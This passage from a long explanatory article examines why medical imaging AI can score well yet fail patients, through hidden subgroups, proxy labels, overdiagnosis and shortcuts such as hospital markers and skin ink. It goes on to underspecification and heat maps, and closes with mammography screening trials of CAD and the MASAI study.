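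If both groups are compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC is the average of their AUCs, weighted by group size. With 80% of cases treated, that gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The published AUC is a little lower, at 0.87, so the group shares or the comparison images must have differed somewhat from these assumptions. If a new version scored 0.99 on treated cases and 0.60 on untreated ones, the weighted average would still be about 0.91, but the new version would be little better than guessing for the patients who most need it.

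Wrong labels may explain part of the gap between the AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77. In Oakden-Rayner's earlier audit, only 60% of the pneumothorax labels were correct when the image showed no drain, though that figure probably rests on about ten images. If 40% of the "untreated cases" were really negatives and scored like other negatives, a true AUC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. This assumption is extreme, because negatives that a program mislabels as pneumothorax probably look less healthy than other negatives. The classifier also missed many real untreated cases, which a radiologist found while reviewing its misses, and this is how the researchers first noticed the problem. Either way, the overall AUC of 0.87 did not reveal the gap.

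Hidden stratification can occur without any misleading object in the image. A hip fracture detector had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Those are also the fractures a tired doctor is most likely to miss.

To find such groups, developers can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, but this works only for subgroups they think of. A radiologist can also study the errors, as happened with the drains. Alternatively, software can sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. For pneumothorax, this produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. Clustering failed to separate the known subgroups in MURA. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because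 training pushes a network to ignore variation that doesn't help it predict the label.

The more common check is to compare results by age, sex and other recorded details. That is worth doing, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these details don't always match the groups where a system fails.

Once the problem is known, choosing better images can help. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a chest drain, had people mark where the pneumothorax was, and still reached AUCs above 0.94. The images came from a different collection, so the result doesn't measure how much the change improved the classifier.

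### Training on pain instead of a severity grade

An accurate label may still measure the wrong thing. Doctors grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Causes outside the knee, such as stress, may add to their pain, or the grade may miss damage inside the knee.

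To tell these apart, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict pain from the X-ray. They used data on 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. Patients had rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations of the other 1,295. Pain was the main target, but they also trained the network to predict the standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

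Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap shrank to 9.7 points among patients with the same standard severity grade, and to 6.1 among patients for whom the network predicted the same severity. The table shows the share of each gap that disappeared.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by standard grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|
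| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

This is good evidence that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard grade misses. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it wasn't simply inferring race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. When trained on a diverse set of patients, the network explained about 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times when trained on an equally large set with no Black patients.

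Pain is closer than a severity grade to what patients care about, but it is still a proxy if the purpose is to choose treatment. Pierson and colleagues estimated that using their measure in place of the grade could raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. They couldn't observe whether those patients would benefit. The best label for that decision would be how much surgery relieved each patient's pain, but that can be measured only in patients who had surgery.

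A pain score also depends on things an X-ray can't show, including painkillers and other illnesses. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade explained 10%. Both figures are low, so neither measure could replace asking a patient how much a knee hurts. The researchers also couldn't determine which features of the X-ray the network used. They suggest giving doctors the network's score as an aid, which seems reasonable.

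### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Developers of cancer detectors usually treat a biopsy result as the most reliable label. A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and decides whether it is cancer. But some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would die of something else before noticing any symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the patient does have cancer.

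In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, Adamson and Welch (2019) argued that machine learning can't solve that problem because it learns from pathologists' diagnoses. Health Imaging quotes their prediction that machine diagnoses of early cancer will be more consistent than human ones but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth".

Suppose a screening programme finds 70 cancers, 10 of which would never have caused harm. A new detector finds 14 more, all confirmed by biopsy. Because it picks up smaller and subtler abnormalities, perhaps 7 of the 14 are harmless. The new detector is better when measured against biopsies, but it also raises the number of overdiagnosed patients from 10 to 17. This is a specification failure because even a detector that agreed with every biopsy would overdiagnose these patients.

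Researchers disagree widely about how common overdiagnosis is. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives a range from about 10% to more than 50% of breast cancers. A team led by Marc Ryser at Duke University estimated that about one in seven cancers found by screening women aged 50 to 74 every two years is overdiagnosed, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*. *Overdiagnosis of screen‐detected breast cancer* (Milch, Aranda and colleagues, 2021) cites an Australian estimate that screening 1,000 women over 25 years leads to about 8 overdiagnosed cancers (range 2 to 21) and prevents about as many deaths.

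Developers can't simply replace the biopsy label with a label for whether the cancer would have caused harm. Milch and colleagues explain that an overdiagnosed cancer looks the same as any other under the microscope, and that doctors can identify one only after the patient has died of another cause. Nearly everyone diagnosed is treated, so there are very few untreated cases to learn from.

In the Miami Herald opinion article *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch propose that several pathologists examine each training biopsy. A biopsy would be labelled "cancer" if they all agreed it was, "not cancer" if they all agreed it wasn't, and would go in a third category if they disagreed. This would preserve information that a yes-or-no label discards, and it could help patients in the third category choose less invasive treatment. But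 agreement among pathologists is also a proxy for how dangerous a cancer is. They may all recognise a tiny cancer that would never grow, or disagree about one that turns out to be dangerous.

Others reply that the judgement belongs at the treatment stage. Paula Gordon, a Canadian radiologist, told a parliamentary committee that overdiagnosis "is only important if it leads to overtreatment" (openparliament.ca). She argued that doctors first have to find a cancer, and can then consider the patient's age, health and wishes. Milch and colleagues also distinguish overdiagnosis from overtreatment, and say that good treatment guidelines can reduce overtreatment.

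This reply is right that a detector shouldn't hide a possible cancer because of a guess about how it will develop. An X-ray program has no information about a patient's heart disease, for instance. But the reply doesn't fully answer Adamson and Welch. Doctors can withhold treatment only if they can tell which cancers are safe to leave, and Milch and colleagues acknowledge that they often can't. A diagnosis also causes distress even if no treatment follows.

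Detectors could at least provide information that helps with the later decision. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* notes that some tools for predicting breast cancer risk don't separate invasive cancer from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells in a milk duct that may never spread. It recommends predicting each type separately. *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians* suggests repeating low-dose scans of small, low-risk spots on the lung to see whether they grow before resorting to surgery or a biopsy. Records of that growth could eventually provide a more useful label than a single biopsy. Only trials with patients can show whether better detection saves lives.

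### Findings that aren't on the list

A classifier can report only the findings its designers listed. Wang and colleagues' original classifier had eight outputs, and eight zeros meant "normal". If an X-ray shows only a broken rib, the correct output under this scheme is eight zeros, the same as for a healthy chest. The classifier might also label an unfamiliar finding as a listed one that looks similar.

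The narrowest systems detect a single finding. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes software that moves likely emergencies to the front of the queue when a radiologist may not see an X-ray for hours, such as overnight. Its designers accepted that about seven in eight alerts would be false if 1% of patients had the condition. They also warned against relying on it to detect small pneumothoraces or to replace a radiologist's full reading.

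That limit on use is clear, but it can still fail in practice. A doctor may assume an X-ray is normal because the software raised no alert, even though the software never checked for pneumonia or a tumour. Moving some patients up the queue also moves others down, including anyone with an urgent condition that isn't on the list.

General models that accept both images and text seem to avoid this problem because users can ask them about any finding, but their answers can be inaccurate. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared several such models with experienced intensive care doctors on X-rays taken after catheter placement. For pneumothorax, the models' average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.500, which a program could get by answering "no" every time. The doctors averaged 0.77 on good-quality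 images and 0.99 on poor ones. Their higher score on poor images is probably due to chance, since there were very few positive cases. The models weren't specialised for radiology, and newer ones may do better.

A model that drafts whole reports can mention far more findings than a classifier with 14 outputs. But if it learns from radiologists' reports, it will also learn to omit what they omit. Leaving out a patient's long-standing enlarged heart may be good practice in a report about a suspected infection, but it would be a missed diagnosis in software that a hospital bought to find enlarged hearts.

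## Why can an accurate imaging system rely on the wrong features?

An image classifier trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong features, because training rewards it for using anything in the image that helps predict the label, whether or not a doctor would consider it relevant. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but isn't what the designers want the system to detect, such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still score well on patients it has never seen, as long as the shortcut also predicts the label in their images.

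### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose developers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 34% of the X-rays from hospital A, which treats very sick patients, and in 1% of those from hospital B. A hypothetical model recognises the hospital from the look of the image and ignores the lungs. It gives every X-ray from A a score of 0.34 and every X-ray from B 0.01.

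The pool contains 350 X-rays with pneumonia and 1,650 without, which makes 577,500 pairs. A tie earns half credit towards the AUC.

| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 340 × 990 = 336,600 | Right order | 336,600 |
| From A | From A | 340 × 660 = 224,400 | Tie | 112,200 |
| From B | From B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | Tie | 4,950 |
| From B | From A | 10 × 660 = 6,600 | Wrong order | 0 |

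The model's AUC is 453,750 / 577,500, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, however, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The model therefore can't help a doctor at hospital A tell which of her patients have pneumonia.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The percentages in this example are close to real ones. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Sorting the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This is higher than 0.79 because the NIH supplied most of the images, and so most of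 the negatives.

The researchers then trained the same kind of network on images from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both. The table shows the AUCs on new patients.

| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals achieved a high AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images. But within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone, so most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. Pooling also raised the score of the network trained only at Mount Sinai, which reached 0.862 on the pooled images, higher than at either hospital separately. A single AUC for "several hospitals" may therefore mostly reflect how much the hospitals differ.

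Pooling the two hospitals' training images did no obvious harm in Indiana, where the network trained on both sets had the highest AUC. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so that AUC is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. It is safer to conclude that a buyer who expected an AUC of 0.93 would have got a lower one.

In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues isolated the cause by changing only how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The gap between the two tests was significant for all four unbalanced training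 sets but not for the balanced one. It is less certain that the shortcut also made the network worse in Indiana, because the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Recognising the hospital was much easier than recognising pneumonia. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside a patient to show left or right, which differs between hospitals. Covering the markers wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

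Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

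Labelling may also have contributed. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images marked an image as showing pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. A network that recognised the hospital could therefore have been learning differences in labelling as well as differences between patients.

### Ink on the skin

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether this ink affected a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin growths. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked images.

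| Image | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 harmless moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because each test used the same moles, differences between patients can't explain the change. The ink more than tripled the false alarms but lowered the AUC only slightly, so someone who checked only the AUC would have missed most of the problem. The ink probably raised the scores of most moles, which left their order much the same but pushed many harmless ones over the threshold.

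The detector also did better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones, so something else around the moles may have been raising the scores, or the closer framing may have helped. The researchers suggest that ink appeared more often around melanomas in the training images. In a later study, Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars, the small rulers that some imaging software prints on pictures. Four of the scale bars cut the detector's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly identifies as harmless, to between 0% and 43.9%.

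### COVID-19 from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers training COVID-19 detectors had few X-rays of infected patients. Many combined a new collection of positive cases with an older collection of X-rays from people without the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind, using positive cases from a repository of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative cases from ChestX-ray14. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis.

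DeGrave and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from the region of Valencia, Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network had lost about half its advantage over chance. The researchers expected networks trained on the Valencia images to do better, because both the positive and the negative cases came from one region. But the AUC for those networks fell even further, from 0.995 on the Valencia images to 0.70 on the American and online ones.

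The researchers checked two less worrying explanations for this drop. Simpler networks might have been less prone to shortcuts, but they had the same gap. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some X-rays labeled positive might have shown no sign of the disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show signs of COVID-19.

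The team then edited individual images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The swap raised the network's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about 4 in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the probability, because people in the collection of COVID-19-positive images tended to be positioned that way.

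Other clues are harder to edit out. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Both depend on the machine and its settings, and they affect the whole image, so cropping can't remove them.

These detectors probably did little direct harm. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, a 2021 review, found none of the COVID-19 imaging models it examined fit for potential clinical use. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis* reports evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors could diagnose the disease with a laboratory test.

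### Beer and refried beans

A shortcut is easy to overlook when the prediction is medically plausible. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) instead trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, which nothing in a knee should reveal. The network for refried beans was still moderately accurate, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a paper on how people talk about AI.

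Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that neural networks trained on X-rays often rely on differences in X-ray equipment or on markers from particular clinics. Diets may well vary between clinics too, which would be enough to link an X-ray to whether the patient eats beans. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers tried to remove these clues but had only marginal success, because the networks found other patterns.

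The result is a warning for anyone who claims to have found new medical information in an image. Pierson and colleagues' network predicted knee pain better than the standard severity grade did, and painful joint damage is a far more plausible basis for that prediction than any feature of the knee would be for predicting whether someone eats beans. But the network could also have achieved above-chance accuracy by recognising the clinic, so that accuracy alone doesn't show that it detected joint damage.

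### When the data don't decide between two rules

In the examples so far, using the shortcut improved the score. Sometimes the data don't favour the shortcut over the real sign of disease, and the training procedure could return a model that uses either, a problem called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish this from what they call structural failure, where the best possible score requires the shortcut.

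A simple model of an epidemic illustrates underspecification. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast an infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. If β is 0.3 a day and D is 10 days, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, the rate is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, and more data from the same weeks would hardly help to tell them apart. But in the first version about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%.

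Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so they can fit the same data in far more ways. To test whether this matters in medicine, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random seed, which set some of the starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs were very similar on 3,712 ordinary test images. The AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller sample is unlikely to explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007).

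The p-value indicates that the extra variation was probably real, but does not show how large it was. For each of the four familiar camera types, the probabilities from two of the networks matched the true frequency of disease about equally well, but for the new camera they diverged markedly. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore get different results depending on which of two apparently identical networks it had installed.

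The same experiment with everyday photographs gave a clearer result, partly because it used more networks. Fifty networks had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies of the images.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to classify skin conditions, changing only the random seed, and compared their accuracy across skin types. Some networks appeared to have larger gaps between skin types than others. For three of the four skin types tested, chance could easily explain the extra variation. For the fourth, a medium-brown type with 798 images, the p-value was 0.03. With four independent tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call the result exploratory. If the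 effect is real, a fairness audit applies only to the network tested, and a company would have to repeat it after every retraining.

Training several networks can help distinguish the two problems. If they all make the same mistake, the feature behind it probably improves accuracy on the training data. If they make different mistakes on unfamiliar images, the data don't determine which features a network learns to use. Both problems can occur in one product. For example, recognising the hospital may improve accuracy on the training data, while the data don't determine whether a network recognises it by the marker or the contrast.

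### What each check can find

D'Amour and colleagues use the term "stress test" for checks that go beyond the usual held-out test. Developers can choose from several stress tests, and each can miss shortcuts that another would reveal.

| Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test at a new hospital | Clues peculiar to the training hospitals | Shortcuts that also work at the new hospital |
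| Separate results by group | Reliance on a recorded detail, such as the hospital | Clues that nobody recorded |
| Alter the image | Whether a chosen feature changes the output | Features that nobody thinks to alter |
| Heat map | Influence from outside the relevant organ | The wrong feature in the right place |
| Retrain with other random seeds | Behaviour that the data leave open | A shortcut that every network learns |

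Testing at a new hospital is the most familiar way to find shortcuts, and it revealed those used by the COVID-19 detectors. But it can miss shortcuts that reflect common medical practice, because these can work at any hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to move, so a network could treat signs of a portable machine as signs of pneumonia and remain accurate at many hospitals. The network would be least useful for patients whose doctors didn't yet suspect pneumonia.

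DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, so a COVID-19 detector could use either detail as a shortcut. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease, which may be right but goes somewhat beyond their measurements. Half the performance disappeared at new hospitals, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on the other available shortcuts.

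Developers can separate results by group without collecting new images. In Zech and colleagues' study, calculating the AUC within each hospital was enough to show the problem, since it was 0.931 for the hospitals combined but 0.805 and 0.733 within them. This method wouldn't have revealed the problem with reversed colours in the emergency department until somebody had thought to record which images had them.

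Researchers at the University of Warwick used this check on models that predict genetic features of a tumour from microscope images, which could replace slower laboratory tests. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports that their 2026 study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. In one of their examples, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model can learn to report a BRAF mutation when it recognises features that go with the instability, which gives wrong results for tumours that have only one of the two.

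When the Warwick team tested models within a single group, such as tumours with the instability or high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially. Shortcuts could well explain this, but some fall is likely even without them, because tumours within one group resemble each other more and are harder to tell apart. Comparing the models with a simple alternative is therefore more informative. For certain predictions, the models reached just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, reached about 75%, so the models improved on grade by only about five percentage points.

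Altering one feature of an image gives the most direct evidence of whether a network relies on it, because everything else stays the same. But an edit can make the image look unnatural, and the network may be responding to that instead. DeGrave and colleagues sensibly used random patches to control for this. They also trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse, which helped to find features that nobody had thought of. This second network altered markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, so the X-rays contained real signs of the disease to learn alongside the shortcuts.

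Covering parts of an image is a simpler version of the same idea. If a network can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs hidden, it must be using something outside them. *Mask of Truth* compared AUCs this way and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The same comparison gave no sign of shortcuts in detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, but the paper warns that they can be better hidden there. Covering the part of the image that shows the disease also covers any shortcut in that part.

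### Heat maps as evidence

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs with software that gradually turned ordinary X-rays into the patient's X-ray and added up how strongly each pixel affected the output along the way. The maps often highlighted markers, the bottom corners and the diaphragm, which gave them specific features to test.

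They concluded that developers should have to use such explanation methods before a model reaches the clinic, but their own experiments support a more modest role for heat maps. The map suggested that the marker mattered, and only the swap showed how much. A worrying map is also stronger evidence than a reassuring one. If the map highlights the bottom corner of a chest X-ray, something is probably wrong, but if it highlights the lung, the network might be responding to disease or to the sharpness of the image there. Hill and colleagues' network for refried beans also produced heat maps, so having a heat map does not show that a network's predictions are medically sound. Heat maps show where a network is sensitive, and *Mask of Truth* notes that a network can focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

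In 2026, a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India, examined heat maps from four newer models that accept both images and text. The New Indian Express reports that they compared the maps with areas radiologists had marked on chest X-rays, using thousands of publicly available images. When the researchers removed diagnostic information, the models located disease less well. The principal investigator suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the map. If so, a map could highlight a likely place for pneumonia without showing why the model reported it.

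The team also asked two radiologists to judge the maps. Both preferred those from a model called MedGemma, although another model, MAIRA-2, ranked higher for overlap with the marked areas. The researchers think this may be because doctors also want to see the area around an abnormality. Two radiologists are too few to establish which model is better, but their preference shows that a high overlap score doesn't guarantee a useful map. Neither the overlap score nor the radiologists' preference establishes which features led to the diagnosis.

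### Is a shortcut a specification failure or a data problem?

Many engineers would call a shortcut a data problem, and changing the data is often the right repair. Zech and colleagues closed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals by balancing the number of pneumonia cases at each. But calling it a data problem can also lead engineers to think that more data would help. Another 100,000 negative X-rays from the same NIH hospital would have made the COVID-19 detectors even better at recognizing images from that hospital.

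A detector that perfectly separated DeGrave and colleagues' two image sources would make no errors in training and have an AUC of 1 on the usual test, yet it would be useless in a clinic where every image came from the same machine. Since a system can meet this objective perfectly and still fail patients, the fault is in the specification, which includes the training images. The retinal networks were also poorly specified, because their design didn't rule out the differences that appeared with a new camera. Errors that remain after balancing are more likely to be ordinary inaccuracy. Zech and colleagues' balanced network had a poor AUC of about 0.74 everywhere, but that figure was no longer misleading.

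It is harder to say what counts as a shortcut when the "wrong" feature carries useful information. A doctor should expect pneumonia more often on a ward full of very sick patients, and a model used at the same two hospitals would give more accurate probabilities if it took the hospital into account. Whether this is a shortcut depends on what the designers want the model to do. The hospital is a good feature for predicting how many beds each hospital will need, but it adds nothing to what a doctor already knows when she is deciding which of her patients has pneumonia. The feature also becomes misleading if the hospital starts admitting different patients or replaces its machines.

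Rewarded shortcuts and underspecification differ in how repairing them affects the test score. Removing a rewarded shortcut will lower the score on the original test, as happened when Zech and colleagues balanced their training data and the AUC fell from as much as 0.899 to 0.739. A developer who chooses models by that score will be reluctant to remove the shortcut. With underspecification, some of the models that score equally well may already behave well, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that selecting for better behaviour need not reduce accuracy on the usual test.

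Developers may find either repair harder as they build more products on large models trained by other organisations. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for detecting shortcuts, warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to many later tasks. A hospital could then balance its own X-rays carefully and still inherit a shortcut from training images it has never seen.

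## Does accurate image reading lead to better care?

Even an imaging system that has learned the right features helps a patient only if the rest of her care works. Someone has to take a usable image, the finding has to reach a clinician who acts on it, and the patient has to attend further tests and get a treatment that works.

Suppose 100 people who visit a clinic have a treatable eye disease. The camera takes usable photographs of 80% of them, the software detects the disease in 95% of those, a nurse refers 90% of the people it flags, 70% of those referred attend, and treatment works for 90% of those who do. About 43 of the 100 then benefit (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.43). Raising the software's sensitivity to 99% would help about two more people, while raising attendance to 90% would help about twelve more.

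Tests on stored images measure only how well software detects signs of disease, which is one step towards a diagnosis. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026) describes a review of studies in which software re-examined the mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who later had an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings. Depending on the study, the software found signs of about 5% to 78% of these cancers on the earlier mammogram. Hannah Milch, a co-author of the review, says this is "very different" from showing that the software would have led to an earlier diagnosis. In a clinic, a radiologist would also have to tell the software's correct mark from its false ones, trust it and recall the woman for more tests.

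### The first detection software for mammograms

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms. CAD software marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist decides whether any need a closer look. The approval followed promising studies on test sets, collections of mammograms that researchers selected in advance.

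*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows how a test set can make such software look more useful than it would be in ordinary screening. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of which were earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%. About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with roughly 5 in 1,000 at an ordinary screening. If the same percentages applied to 2,000 women at an ordinary screening, radiologists using CAD would find about one more cancer and recall about 140 more women without cancer.

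*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how CAD spread in the United States. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD, which it made whether or not the software helped patients. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. It cost over $400 million a year.

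Seven of 43 American facilities with detailed records began using CAD between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

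Lehman and colleagues then compared 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

CAD improved none of the standard measures of accuracy, even when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with it. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Women weren't randomly assigned to CAD in either period, so hidden differences between facilities could have affected the results, but a large benefit would probably have shown up anyway.

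The software marked suspicious areas, as its designers had specified, but it left radiologists the hardest part of the job, deciding which marks were cancer. Lehman and colleagues wrote that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

### The Swedish trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, so software can be useful if it saves one of them work. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial of the older technology, concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two without it. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a newer system in a similar role. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women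 to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software showed marks only for scores of 8 and above, because the designers feared that more marks would disturb the readers or cause false alarms. Radiologists first read each mammogram without marks. They were also told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms.

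The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the interval cancers from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
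| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

The 44% reduction in readings follows mostly from the design. If one mammogram in ten gets a second reading, radiologists do 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is 45% fewer however accurate the scores are. More impressively, they found 29% more cancers with fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women.

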